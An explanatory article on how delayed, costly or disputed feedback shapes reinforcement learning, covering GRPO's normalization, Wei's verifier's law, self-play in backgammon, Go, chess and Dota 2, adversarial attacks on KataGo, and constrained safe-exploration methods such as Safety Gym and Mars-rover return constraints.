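# How delayed or contested feedback affects learning in self-play and reinforcement learning

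## What makes feedback fast, cheap and undisputed?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and receiving a score that is higher when things go well. Unlike in supervised learning, where every training example comes with its correct answer, the program is never shown the correct action. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train programs to play Go and arcade games and to steer stratospheric balloons. Since about 2022, it has also become a standard stage in training large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

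Whether feedback is fast and undisputed depends largely on where the score comes from. In chess, the rules determine the score as soon as the game ends, and nobody disputes a checkmate. A doctor who changes a patient's drug may wait months to learn whether the change helped, and two teachers who mark the same essay may disagree with no fact to settle the matter.

### The reinforcement learning loop

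The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) uses the example of a drone that serves as a flying phone mast. In a simplified version, the drone's controller observes a *state* (position, battery level, where the users are) at each step and chooses an *action*, such as hovering over a crowd or flying to the charging station. The environment responds with a *reward*, here the number of users served, and a new state. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, and is now usually a neural network. An *episode* is one complete run, from first action to last.

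Suppose the battery is nearly empty. Hovering earns 5 now, after which the drone drops out and earns nothing more. Flying to the charger earns nothing for two steps and then 5 in each of the two steps that remain. The learner compares such sequences by their *return*, the sum of the rewards, with each later reward shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of waiting:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

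With γ = 0.9, hovering returns 5 and charging returns 0 + 0 + 4.05 + 3.65 = 7.70. With γ = 0.5, charging returns only 1.88, so hovering returns more. The rewards are the same, so the designer's choice of discount determines which action the learner should prefer.

The *value function* gives a policy's expected return from a given state. If the policy hovers or charges with equal probability, the value of the low-battery state (at γ = 0.9) is 6.35. Charging is then 1.35 better than average and hovering 1.35 worse. This difference is the action's *advantage*, and many methods learn by making actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The learner has to estimate these figures from episodes, which means sometimes trying actions that look worse.

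### One GRPO update on eight answers

A language model working on a maths problem fits the same loop. The state is the problem plus the text written so far, each action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the policy is the model itself. The model usually receives one reward, at the end, when a verifier compares the final answer with the answer key and returns 1 or 0.

To turn that reward into an advantage, the learner needs a baseline, which is an estimate of the expected reward. The older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the second network. GRPO samples several answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline.

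If two of eight answers are right, the rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation σ is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each right answer scores (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one scores (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The optimizer makes every token of the right answers more likely, with weight 1.73, and every token of the wrong ones less likely, with weight 0.58. Practical versions also limit how far the model can move in one step. Some formulas, including the one in *SPPO* (2026), use the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight and gives scores of +1.62 and −0.54, in the same ratio.

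| Right answers out of 8 | Score of each right answer | Score of each wrong answer | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for right-or-wrong rewards the update from one problem is exactly σ × (s̄₊ − s̄₋). Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards for the model's answers to that problem, s̄₊ is the average direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make the right answers more likely, and s̄₋ is the same for the wrong ones. If the model gives eight answers and all are right or all are wrong, σ is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, however accurate the verifier. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems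 with recorded solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of such groups at 44% for groups of eight. A problem that the model solves 5% of the time yields eight wrong answers in about two groups out of three.

Researchers disagree about whether to divide by σ. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the division favours questions where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. These questions have a smaller σ, as the table shows, so they still get less weight than an even split. The division narrows the gap because the update then scales with σ instead of σ². A question with one right answer in eight gets 66% of the weight of an even split with the division, and 44% without it. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves the division out. Another, DAPO, keeps it but discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and samples replacements.

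This kind of update also requires many scores. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question from a set of about 144,000 questions, so a single pass through the set would require about 9.2 million scores. A trained reward model supplied the scores. A person who spent one minute on each answer would need around 77 years of full-time work.

### Four properties, and two kinds of delay

People who call feedback "verifiable" tend to treat four separate questions as one: how late the feedback arrives, how much it costs, how often it is wrong, and whether anyone can say what "right" is. Feedback can easily do well on some of these and badly on others. Five-year survival after an operation is slow and expensive to measure, but hardly anyone would dispute the result. A reader can give an opinion of an essay within minutes, and the next reader may hold the opposite one.

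Feedback can be late in two ways. The first is that it comes after a long chain of actions, any of which may have mattered. A chess program playing itself can finish a game in seconds, but it gets only one number to judge dozens of moves by. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a toy problem in which the first choice alone decides whether the final reward is 1 or 0. The learner must work out from the final reward that the later choices were irrelevant. GRPO doesn't distinguish between steps within an answer, so a mistake halfway through a solution that ends correctly gets the same +1.73 as every other step.

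The other problem is a result that is reported late. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) gives the example of recommender systems, where the true reward depends on what the user does with the item and may take weeks to determine. The paper puts the horizon at months for online advertising and drug therapies. Even if there is only one action to credit, the learner must either wait or keep acting under a policy that it cannot yet correct. Discounting also affects this delay differently from a delay of many actions. At γ = 0.99 per action, a reward that arrives 500 actions later counts for less than 1% of its value, while a reward that arrives three months after a single action, with no further actions in between, loses nothing. More computing power shortens the wait when many actions come before the reward, but it does not shorten a drug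 trial.

Getting feedback requires both making an attempt and judging it. In a simulator, both take almost no resources. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that data there is effectively unlimited and a bad action harms nobody. On a real system, every attempt uses machine time, tries customers' patience or risks patients' health, even if reading the result takes no effort.

People often confuse error with disagreement. A verdict can be wrong only if there is a fact it should match. If a test suite accepts a broken program, somebody can find the bug and add a test. But if competent judges split evenly between two essays, asking more judges only measures the split more precisely. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives a formal version of this point: where annotators' disagreement is irreducible, no verifier that always returns the same verdict for the same answer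 can be perfectly accurate. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues found a similar problem in industry, where the owners of a system often don't have a clear picture of what they want to optimize and discover further requirements once a learner has started maximizing the first one.

The placements in the following table are rough judgements.

| Task | How late is the verdict? | What does it cost? | How often is it wrong? | Is there an agreed "right"? |
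|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess game | Dozens of moves, but seconds in simulation | Almost nothing | Never, for the result of the game | Yes |
| Unit-tested program | Many tokens; then seconds or minutes to run the tests | Little, once somebody has written the tests | Whenever the tests have gaps or are too strict | Mostly, as far as the specification goes |
| Film recommendation | Seconds for a click, weeks for satisfaction | Little to record; a bad suggestion costs goodwill | Often, if a click stands for enjoyment | Only viewer by viewer |
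| Clinical treatment | Months or years, often over several decisions | High, with possible harm to the patient | Often in a single case, since patients also recover or decline for other reasons | Largely for survival, less for trade-offs with quality of life |
| Essay | Many tokens; then minutes to read | A competent reader's time | Hard to define beyond factual mistakes | No, apart from the facts |
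| Forecast of a government policy's effects | Months to decades | Little to look up, but a trial run is rarely possible | One outcome says little about a stated probability | Often on what happened, seldom on what the policy caused |

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites thalidomide, which chemists could synthesize before biologists could verify its long-term side effects. A learner rewarded for short-term results would have scored the drug well. The early feedback was cheap and may even have been accurate about those results.

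The film row shows that GRPO's usual normalization can erase the difference between a consensus and a single vote. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) studies language models that recommend items when different people have given different answers to the same request. A natural reward is the share of people who named the recommended item. Suppose one list out of eight contains an item that one person in 40 named, and the other seven contain none of the named items. The successful list gets a reward of 1/40, and dividing by the group's tiny standard deviation raises its score to +2.65. Its score would be the same if all 40 people had named the item. In one run with this averaged reward, training diverged after about 850 steps. Another model trained normally with an added control on length, and the paper treats the amplification as a worst case.

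### Verifier's law

In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed a general rule about all this in an essay, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. He starts from the observation that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a while to solve and moments to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work either way, and a new diet is easy to propose but would take years to verify. His law has two parts. The ease of training an AI system on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. By "verifiable" he means five conditions:

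1. Everyone agrees what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The verdict tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. The verdict can rank solutions by degree, beyond pass or fail.

The first condition concerns agreement, the second clock delay, the third roughly cost, and the fourth error. None of them concerns how many actions a task takes. Wei counts the few seconds of checking from when the solution is finished, so a task that takes an agent ten thousand actions and a full working day could satisfy all five conditions. Taken literally, the law implies that such a task should be about as easy to train on as a short one with the same checker, which seems doubtful.

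Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved most of them. But he also remarks that benchmarks which fail the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. This weakens his argument considerably, because if researchers mostly build tests that are easy to mark, the record of solved tests contains few hard-to-mark tasks for comparison. His main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for better solutions to problems such as packing 11 hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon. AlphaEvolve meets all five conditions, but Wei describes it as a sophisticated form of guess-and-check aimed at one problem at a time, so it is at best indirect evidence about training a model that must handle new problems.

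There is better evidence that some tasks are easier to check than others. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) measured how well language models judge proposed solutions. Relative to their accuracy as solvers, the models were more accurate judges on sudoku, 3SAT logic puzzles and two sets of maths problems than on other tasks. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) counted the tool calls models needed to find an answer on the web and to check one, and found that the difference grew as the questions got harder. Neither result shows that models are proportionally easier to train on tasks that are easier to check.

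Verifiability may also depend on more than the task itself. Wei accepts that people can improve it, for instance by writing an answer key or good test cases in advance. The essay *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* goes further, using a coding task that asks models to reproduce an experiment and has 14 separate requirements. When attempts were graded pass or fail, nearly every model failed until GPT-5, and the ability seemed to appear all at once. Counting the requirements met showed improvement from GPT-3.5 onward, which favours Wei's fifth condition. But the essay also argues that early models' attempts were so far off that even a verifier would have had little to separate, so the obstacle was the attempts rather than the task. In GRPO terms, a group of eight hopeless answers has a σ of zero. The essay measured models on this one task without training any, so it suggests only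 a qualification to the law.

"Proportional" is the easiest part of Wei's law to test. Researchers can hold a task fixed and weaken one condition at a time, for example by flipping a known share of the verdicts or delaying the reward by a set number of steps. A steady decline in learning would fit Wei's wording. If learners tolerate a good deal of random error but fail badly when the errors follow a pattern, then a single scale of verifiability is too coarse. The second half of the law is harder to test, because anyone can claim that an easily checked problem that remains unsolved was never solvable. Wei does give a rough timeline, since he expects any solvable problem that meets all five conditions to be solved within a few years.

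## Why did self-play work so well in board games?

Board games meet most of Wei's conditions, but each game still provides only one result, a win or a loss, by which to judge dozens of moves. The strongest game programs handle this with *self-play*, in which a program plays against itself, and with methods that produce feedback at every move instead of once per game.

### TD-Gammon

An early success was TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro built at IBM around a small neural network. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, explains that the network estimates how likely each side is to win from a given position, and the program uses these estimates to choose moves for both sides. The training rule, temporal-difference learning, corrects the network after every move by shifting its earlier estimates towards its newest one. At the end of the game, it shifts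 them towards the actual result.

The network started with random weights, so its first games often ran to hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in a normal game. It still learned elementary tactics within a few thousand games. After 200,000 games, a version that received only the raw board position roughly matched Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games. Later versions also received features that Tesauro had designed by hand, and version 2.1 lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point.

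TD-Gammon's best results therefore depended partly on human expertise, but experts also learned from the program. For 30 years, nearly all of them had played certain opening rolls the same way. TD-Gammon's analysis ranked another move higher, and the old choice almost disappeared from tournaments.

### How AlphaZero gets a target for every move

AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, adds a search to this scheme. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a loop with five steps:

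1. The network takes in a position and outputs a probability **p** for each move and a value *v*, its estimate of the result on a scale from −1 (loss) to +1 (win).
2. A tree search looks ahead from that position 800 times. Each time it follows moves that have a high probability, a high average value so far or few previous visits, until it reaches a position that is new to the search. The network evaluates that position, and the search adds the value to the average of every move on the way there.
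3. The share of visits that each move received becomes a second set of probabilities, **π**. The program draws its actual move from **π**.
4. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends. The rules then give the result *z*, which is −1, 0 or +1.
5. Training adjusts the network so that **p** moves closer to **π** and *v* moves closer to *z*. The updated network plays the next games.

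The quantity that training minimizes has one term for each of these aims, plus a term that keeps the network's parameters θ small:

l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

Suppose the network gives three possible moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The search visits them 200, 560 and 40 times, so **π** is 25%, 70% and 5%. After the search, the second move looks better than the first. Training changes the network's scores for the moves in proportion to **π** − **p**, which is −0.35, +0.40 and −0.05. If the network estimated *v* = +0.2 and the player then lost, the squared error of the value estimate is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44, and training lowers the estimate for that position.

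The loss term that trains the move probabilities doesn't include the game's result, *z*. If a player makes a good second move but loses because of a blunder 30 moves later, training still makes that second move more likely. GRPO, by contrast, judges every step of an answer by the final result alone.

The result matters indirectly, through the value estimates that the search averages. At the start of training these estimates are noise, so the only reliable information comes from finished games and from lines of search that reach the end of a game. Presumably the network first learns to judge positions near the end, and the search then uses those judgments to evaluate earlier positions. A single result is also a noisy label, since a player can lose from a winning position, but over millions of games the errors largely average out.

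Search made AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's Go-only predecessor, much stronger. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated it on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The network rated 3,055 when it always played its most probable move without search, and 5,185 with search. The search therefore gives the network a much stronger player to imitate at every move, and no human has to supply it.

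The search needs a simulator that can play out a move and then return to the earlier position. AlphaZero has the complete rules of the game and can run 800 of these simulations before each move. A doctor can't give a patient one drug, watch the outcome and then return to the starting point to try another.

### Games played and strength reached

The original papers give these figures for the two DeepMind programs. For TD-Gammon, the number of games comes from the Wikipedia article *TD-Gammon*.

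| Program | Games of self-play | Training time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon 2.1 | 1.5 million | not stated | Lost to Robertie by 1 point over 40 games |
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 4.9 million | 3 days | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 29 million | 40 days | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses |
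| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Beat Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 34 hours | Beat the 3-day AlphaGo Zero 60–40 |

AlphaGo Lee defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and a later version, AlphaGo Master, beat top professionals 60–0 online. Stockfish was a champion chess program, and Elmo was a champion program in shogi (Japanese chess).

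The training times are short because DeepMind used a lot of hardware. AlphaZero generated about 1,360 chess games per second on 5,000 of Google's specialized AI chips. A person playing ten games a day would need roughly 12,000 years to play 44 million.

In the match against Stockfish, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 70 million, so AlphaZero's advantage can't have come from examining more positions. But the match compared two complete systems on different hardware, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the learning method. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning in games, credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that one design could be both general and strong.

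DeepMind also compared AlphaGo Zero with a network of the same design trained to predict human experts' moves. That network predicted professionals' moves more accurately, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. Imitation rewards a program for repeating experts' mistakes, whereas self-play rewards it for winning, even with moves a human would not have played.

### The value of an equal opponent

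A beginner who plays only against a world champion loses every game, so they can't tell from the results which moves were less bad. In GRPO terms, the rewards have a standard deviation of zero. A program that plays against a copy of itself, taking each side equally often, scores about half the points however weak it is.

In a game without draws, σ is largest at that even split. The result also carries the most information there, with one bit when the chance of winning is 50%, compared with about 0.61 bits at 15% and 0.08 bits at 1%. The opponent improves at the same rate as the learner, so nobody has to arrange a series of increasingly strong opponents. Draws reduce the benefit of even matches, which matters in chess because strong, evenly matched players draw often.

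Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the same reasoning to measure the strength of OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2. They tried to avoid test opponents that it would beat more than 85% or less than 15% of the time, because those games gave less useful information.

Researchers needed separate test opponents because a program's score against itself stays near one half whether or not it is improving. Self-play can also cycle through strategies, because a program that only has to beat its latest version may forget how to beat older ones that played differently. OpenAI Five therefore played 80% of its training games against its current version and 20% against past versions, favoring those it did not yet beat reliably.

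### OpenAI Five and a game of 20,000 steps

In Dota 2, two teams of five characters fight to destroy each other's base. A game lasts around 45 minutes, and OpenAI Five acted 7.5 times per second, or about 20,000 times per game. Berner and colleagues put a typical game of chess at 80 moves and a game of Go at 150. OpenAI Five also relied on PPO and its value estimates, with no tree search to provide a target for each move.

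The delay was a serious problem because later rewards were discounted more heavily. Berner and colleagues describe the discount factor, γ, by its *horizon*, the time per step divided by (1 − γ), which is roughly how far ahead rewards still count. In several of their experiments γ was 0.9993, a horizon of about three minutes. At that horizon, a win 20,000 steps away keeps less than a millionth of its value, so the learner gets practically no credit for an opening move that helps to win the game. By the end of the main run, the horizon was 14 minutes, and the same win would keep about 4% of its value.

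The developers therefore added intermediate rewards. Winning was worth 5 points, destroying a defensive tower earned 2.25 to 4.5, a hero's death subtracted 1, and collecting gold and experience earned small amounts. The developers chose these values using their own knowledge of the game. To stop both teams from accumulating points together, they subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each hero's reward.

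To test whether the extra rewards were necessary, Berner and colleagues trained a version on wins and losses alone, with a horizon of one hour. It learned much more slowly, but it reached 155 on their rating scale, where random play scores 0, a simple hand-written program about 105, and the version that beat the world champions 254. The final result alone could therefore train a fairly competent player across 20,000 steps, given enough games. The experiment was too small to show whether that player could have eventually beaten professionals.

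The extra rewards may also have kept training from finding an improvement. A team member found by accident that setting 128 of the model's parameters to zero made it win about 55% of its games against the unchanged version. Berner and colleagues believe training missed this change because it barely affected the intermediate rewards.

Old data also hindered learning. In the first version of the system, machines played a whole game before sending it for training. By then the data could be hours old and thousands of updates out of date, and Berner and colleagues found that learning from it was often useless or harmful. The final system sent about 34 seconds of play at a time. It could train on these fragments because they contained intermediate rewards and because it used the value estimate in place of the rewards from the rest of the game. When the developers deliberately delayed the data by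 about eight versions of the model, or a few minutes, training slowed significantly.

The amount of play made all this feasible. By April 2019, training had gone through about 220,000 iterations of 32 updates, and each update used one to three million steps, for a total of at least 7 trillion. Training reused some steps, but the total still corresponds to more than 10,000 years of play at normal speed. The developers ran the game on 80,000 to 172,800 processor cores at a time.

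OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, 2–0 under rules that allowed only 17 of the game's 117 heroes. OpenAI then opened it to the public for four days to find out whether people could exploit it. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, or about 99% if we exclude the 3,140 wins in which the human team abandoned the game. Of the 3,193 teams that played, 29 beat it at least once.

### KataGo's blind spot

Having human players search for weaknesses is a fairly mild test. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) ran a harsher one by training a second program solely to beat KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned mainly through AlphaZero-style self-play. This second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

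The attacking program wins by leading KataGo into serious blunders, even though it doesn't play Go well in general. In the best-known attack, which researchers call cyclic, KataGo forms a ring of stones and rates the ring as safe until the attacker captures it. Wang and colleagues found that the attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and that human experts could learn it and beat the programs without a computer's help.

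KataGo lost those games under the rules, so the referee scored them correctly. The losses more likely came from the range of positions that KataGo met in training. If both copies of a program misjudge the same kind of position, neither plays to create it, and the mistake decides few games. The results then stay even and don't reveal the problem.

Tesauro warned in 1995 that in games without dice, self-play might explore only a narrow range of positions and settle on "some horrible strategy that nevertheless gives self-consistent results". Backgammon's dice force players into varied positions. AlphaZero adds random noise to its move probabilities for the same purpose, but it can still visit only a tiny share of the possible positions. Its 44 million chess games, at about 80 moves each, contain roughly 3.5 billion positions, while *Learning to Play* puts the number of possible chess positions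 at 10⁴⁷. The program relies on its network to generalize to the rest.

Adding the missing positions to the training data has not been enough to solve the problem. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others: training the program on hand-built positions of the dangerous kind, training it over several rounds against new attackers, and changing the design of the network. Some of the defences worked against known attacks, but newly trained attackers defeated all three. Most of the reliable new attacks were variants of the cyclic attack. The programs had apparently learned to handle particular examples without learning the general rule, so wider coverage seems to be only part of the answer. Tseng and colleagues identify two gaps, in the diversity of training and in how efficiently defences generalize.

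## How do quick, cheap outcomes make exploration safer?

A Go program can explore more safely than a robot. If it misjudges a position, it loses a game and starts the next one from an empty board, whereas a robot that misjudges a staircase may break itself or injure someone. Both have to take some risks, because a reinforcement learner learns what an action is worth by taking it, or by taking a similar one and generalizing. Trying actions with uncertain results is called *exploration*, and a learner that never does it may keep using the first tolerable strategy it finds. One simple rule for exploring is to choose the action that looks best 95% of the time and a random action otherwise.

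*Safe exploration* means limiting the harm a learner causes while it learns by trial and error. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that learners without a memory of past experience or a model of their environment have to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. Logs of a system's past operation are only a partial substitute. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues expect safety violations to be very rare in the logs of real systems, so a learner that studies them sees few examples of what to avoid.

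Failure in a simulator has almost no lasting consequences because a *reset* command returns everything to the starting state. Many exploration methods steer the learner towards states it has rarely visited. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, note that the guarantees behind these methods assume *ergodicity*, meaning that the learner can eventually get from any state to any other. Most physical systems violate this assumption; a crashed helicopter, for example, can't fly back to its launch pad. In a simulator, a reset lets the learner start again even after a crash.

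### Harmful actions before the first warning

Suppose an agent takes 10 actions a minute and, because of one bad habit, 5% of them are harmful. It then takes 0.5 harmful actions a minute on average. The number that it takes while waiting for the first harm to show is this rate multiplied by the delay:

| Harm shows after | Expected harmful actions in the meantime |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.5 |
| 1 hour | 30 |
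| 1 day | 720 |
| 1 week | 5,040 |

To get back to 0.5 with a delay of a week, the agent would have to slow down to 10 actions a week, or its developers would have to find an earlier sign of the harm. These figures are optimistic, since a single warning may not be enough to identify the habit. A short delay also only limits repetition and does not prevent the first harmful action, which matters most if that action is catastrophic.

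Fast episodes make rare failures easier to detect. If a policy fails once in 10,000 episodes, it takes about 30,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, built a simulator that runs a four-legged robot at around a million steps per second. At that speed, 30,000 episodes of 1,000 steps would take about 30 seconds. A real robot that acted 20 times a second would need about 17 days, not counting the time to pick it up after each fall.

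Exploration is safer when trials are isolated from the real world. In a simulator, the 5,040 harmful actions in the table are only entries in a log. Quick, cheap outcomes don't provide this protection. A film service learns within seconds whether a viewer clicked, but a real viewer has still seen the bad suggestion.

### Constrained reinforcement learning

A designer could discourage harm by subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward. Ray and colleagues object that nobody can tell before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If it is too small, the agent learns unsafe behavior, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. They recommend keeping two separate scores, the usual reward and a *cost*, such as 1 for every step in which a robot touches something fragile. The learner's problem is then to

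maximize J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_r(π) is the expected return of the policy π, J_c(π) is its expected total cost per episode, and d is a limit that a person chooses.

A common way to enforce the limit is with a multiplier, λ, which acts as a price on each unit of cost. Training improves the policy on J_r − λJ_c, and it also adjusts the price according to the measured cost:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d))

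The penalty weight rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. The step size η determines how quickly the weight changes.

When cost reports arrive late, the penalty weight λ lags behind the policy. Suppose the agent's cost is 65 when λ is 0, the limit is 25, and each unit of λ lowers the cost by 10, so the right value of λ is 4. With a step size η of 0.02, the first update adds 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 to λ, and the cost falls to 57. If reports arrive on time, the cost approaches 25 smoothly. If they arrive five rounds late, λ stays at 0 through round 5, then climbs to 4 in round 10. The reports arriving then are still from rounds when λ was 0, so λ keeps rising past 4.

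| Round | Cost, reports on time | Cost, reports five rounds late | λ, reports five rounds late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | 65 | 0 |
| 5 | 38 | 65 | 0 |
| 10 | 29 | 25 | 4.0 |
| 16 | 26 | 1 | 6.4 |
| 22 | 25 | 23 | 4.2 |
| 28 | 25 | 39 | 2.6 |

By round 16 the agent is far more cautious than the limit requires, which would normally reduce its reward. The price then also falls too far, and by round 28 the cost is more than 50% above the limit. With a delay of eight rounds or more, the swings in this example never die out. Delay forces the designer to choose between overshooting and correcting slowly. At a delay of five rounds, a step size one third as large prevents the swings, but the total cost above the limit, summed over all rounds, is then about 600, compared with 200 when reports arrive on time and the step size is unchanged.

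Real policies also need time to adapt when the multiplier changes, so the multiplier can overshoot even when the agent receives its costs at every step. PPOPID tries to damp this overshoot by also using the size of the current excess and how fast it is changing. In a comparison by Tomilin and colleagues, PPOPID exceeded the limit by less during training than the plain multiplier method on every task where either exceeded it. If costs were reported late, PPOPID's estimate of how fast they are changing would presumably be out of date too.

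The number of unsafe steps can also arrive as a single total at the end of an episode. This doesn't affect the multiplier's update, which uses only the total. But the policy has the same problem as a chess program that gets one result for dozens of moves, because a total of 25 unsafe steps out of 1,000 doesn't show which steps were unsafe.

### Safety Gym and its successors

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a set of simulated environments for comparing methods of this kind. A robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards such as fragile vases and moving objects. Ray and colleagues ran five algorithms three times on each of 18 environments, with a limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. Two of the three robots trained for 10 million steps, so a run that exactly met the limit in every episode would contain 250,000 unsafe steps, which hardly anyone would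 accept outside a simulator.

The table gives the averages relative to ordinary PPO, which ignores the costs. TRPO is an older algorithm related to PPO, and CPO recalculates its penalty from scratch at every update.

| Method | Final return | Final excess over the limit | Cost rate over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
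| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The multiplier methods nearly met the limit but lost between two thirds and three quarters of the return. On the four-legged robot, PPO with a multiplier earned a return of zero. Its low cost there is weak evidence of safe learning, since a robot that never learns the task has few chances to break vases.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) followed as a successor. Tomilin and colleagues then moved the whole training loop onto graphics chips, and their simulator's top speed was 25 to 180 times that of Safety-Gymnasium on the three tasks they compared. This speed let them run seven safe methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with 500 million steps per run and usually ten runs per setting. No method was best in every setting. PPO with a multiplier was the only one to stay within the limit on every task at the two harder levels,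 but its rewards were low. P3O, which raises its penalty when the agent breaks the limit, most often had the highest reward among the safe policies.

On almost every task where violations occurred, P3O also exceeded the cost limit by more during training than the other three methods Tomilin and colleagues examined in this way. In one task, a humanoid robot has to walk without breaking a speed limit. All four methods met the cost limit by the end, but three had exceeded it during training, and P3O's average excess was larger than the entire permitted cost. If training happens in a simulator, only the final policy matters and P3O may be the better choice. On a physical robot, the violations during training would matter too.

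Letting an agent fail freely at first and imposing the limit later had mixed results when Tomilin and colleagues tried it at the hardest level. They trained without a constraint for half the steps and then switched to a safe method. This helped a two-legged walker that had to step around hazards, but in a task with a robot arm, all but one of the methods ended up over the limit.

Both Safety Gym and CRAX supply the cost at every step, so these results don't measure the effect of a delayed cost. The swings in the worked example follow from the update rule, but their size for a real policy is an open question here.

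### Exploring only where return is possible

Moldovan and Abbeel define safety without a list of costs. They call a policy safe if the agent can still get home, with at least a chosen probability δ, whenever somebody calls it back:

E[P(reach s₀ from S_T)] ≥ δ

Here s₀ is the home state, T is the random moment of the recall, and S_T is the agent's state at that moment. The average covers both chance and the agent's uncertainty about its environment, so a single return plan has to work despite that uncertainty. Suppose the way back from some state is either up or left, with equal probability, and the agent can't undo a wrong turn. A way back certainly exists, but the agent can't find it more than half the time under any plan, so it shouldn't go to that state if δ is 0.9.

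Deciding whether any policy meets this condition is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case efficiently. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore impose a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. The stricter condition guarantees safety but also rejects some safe policies.

The method was tested in a simulation of a Mars rover, using terrain data for a 2 km by 1 km area. Communication with Earth takes 16.6 minutes, during which the rover can drive about 20 meters, so it can't wait for a human to judge every move. It can descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it can drive into a crater that it can't leave. The table shows how much each explorer reduced its uncertainty about the terrain (measured as entropy) in 15,000 steps.

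| Required probability of return, δ | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater, which explains why even the strictest constraint more than doubled what the rover learned. But among the constrained rovers, a more cautious one with δ = 0.98 learned about a fifth as much as the one with δ = 0.70. Moldovan and Abbeel also tried a constraint that relied on the average prediction and ignored its uncertainty. Even at δ = 0.98, that rover did as badly as the unconstrained one.

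Being able to return isn't enough. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) reports a similar experiment on a smaller patch of Mars. The full method, which required both safe terrain and a safe way back, explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach. A version that ignored the way back soon reached a spot with no safe path to its next target. Another version required only a way back, but its model treated every state as reachable, so the requirement ruled nothing out.

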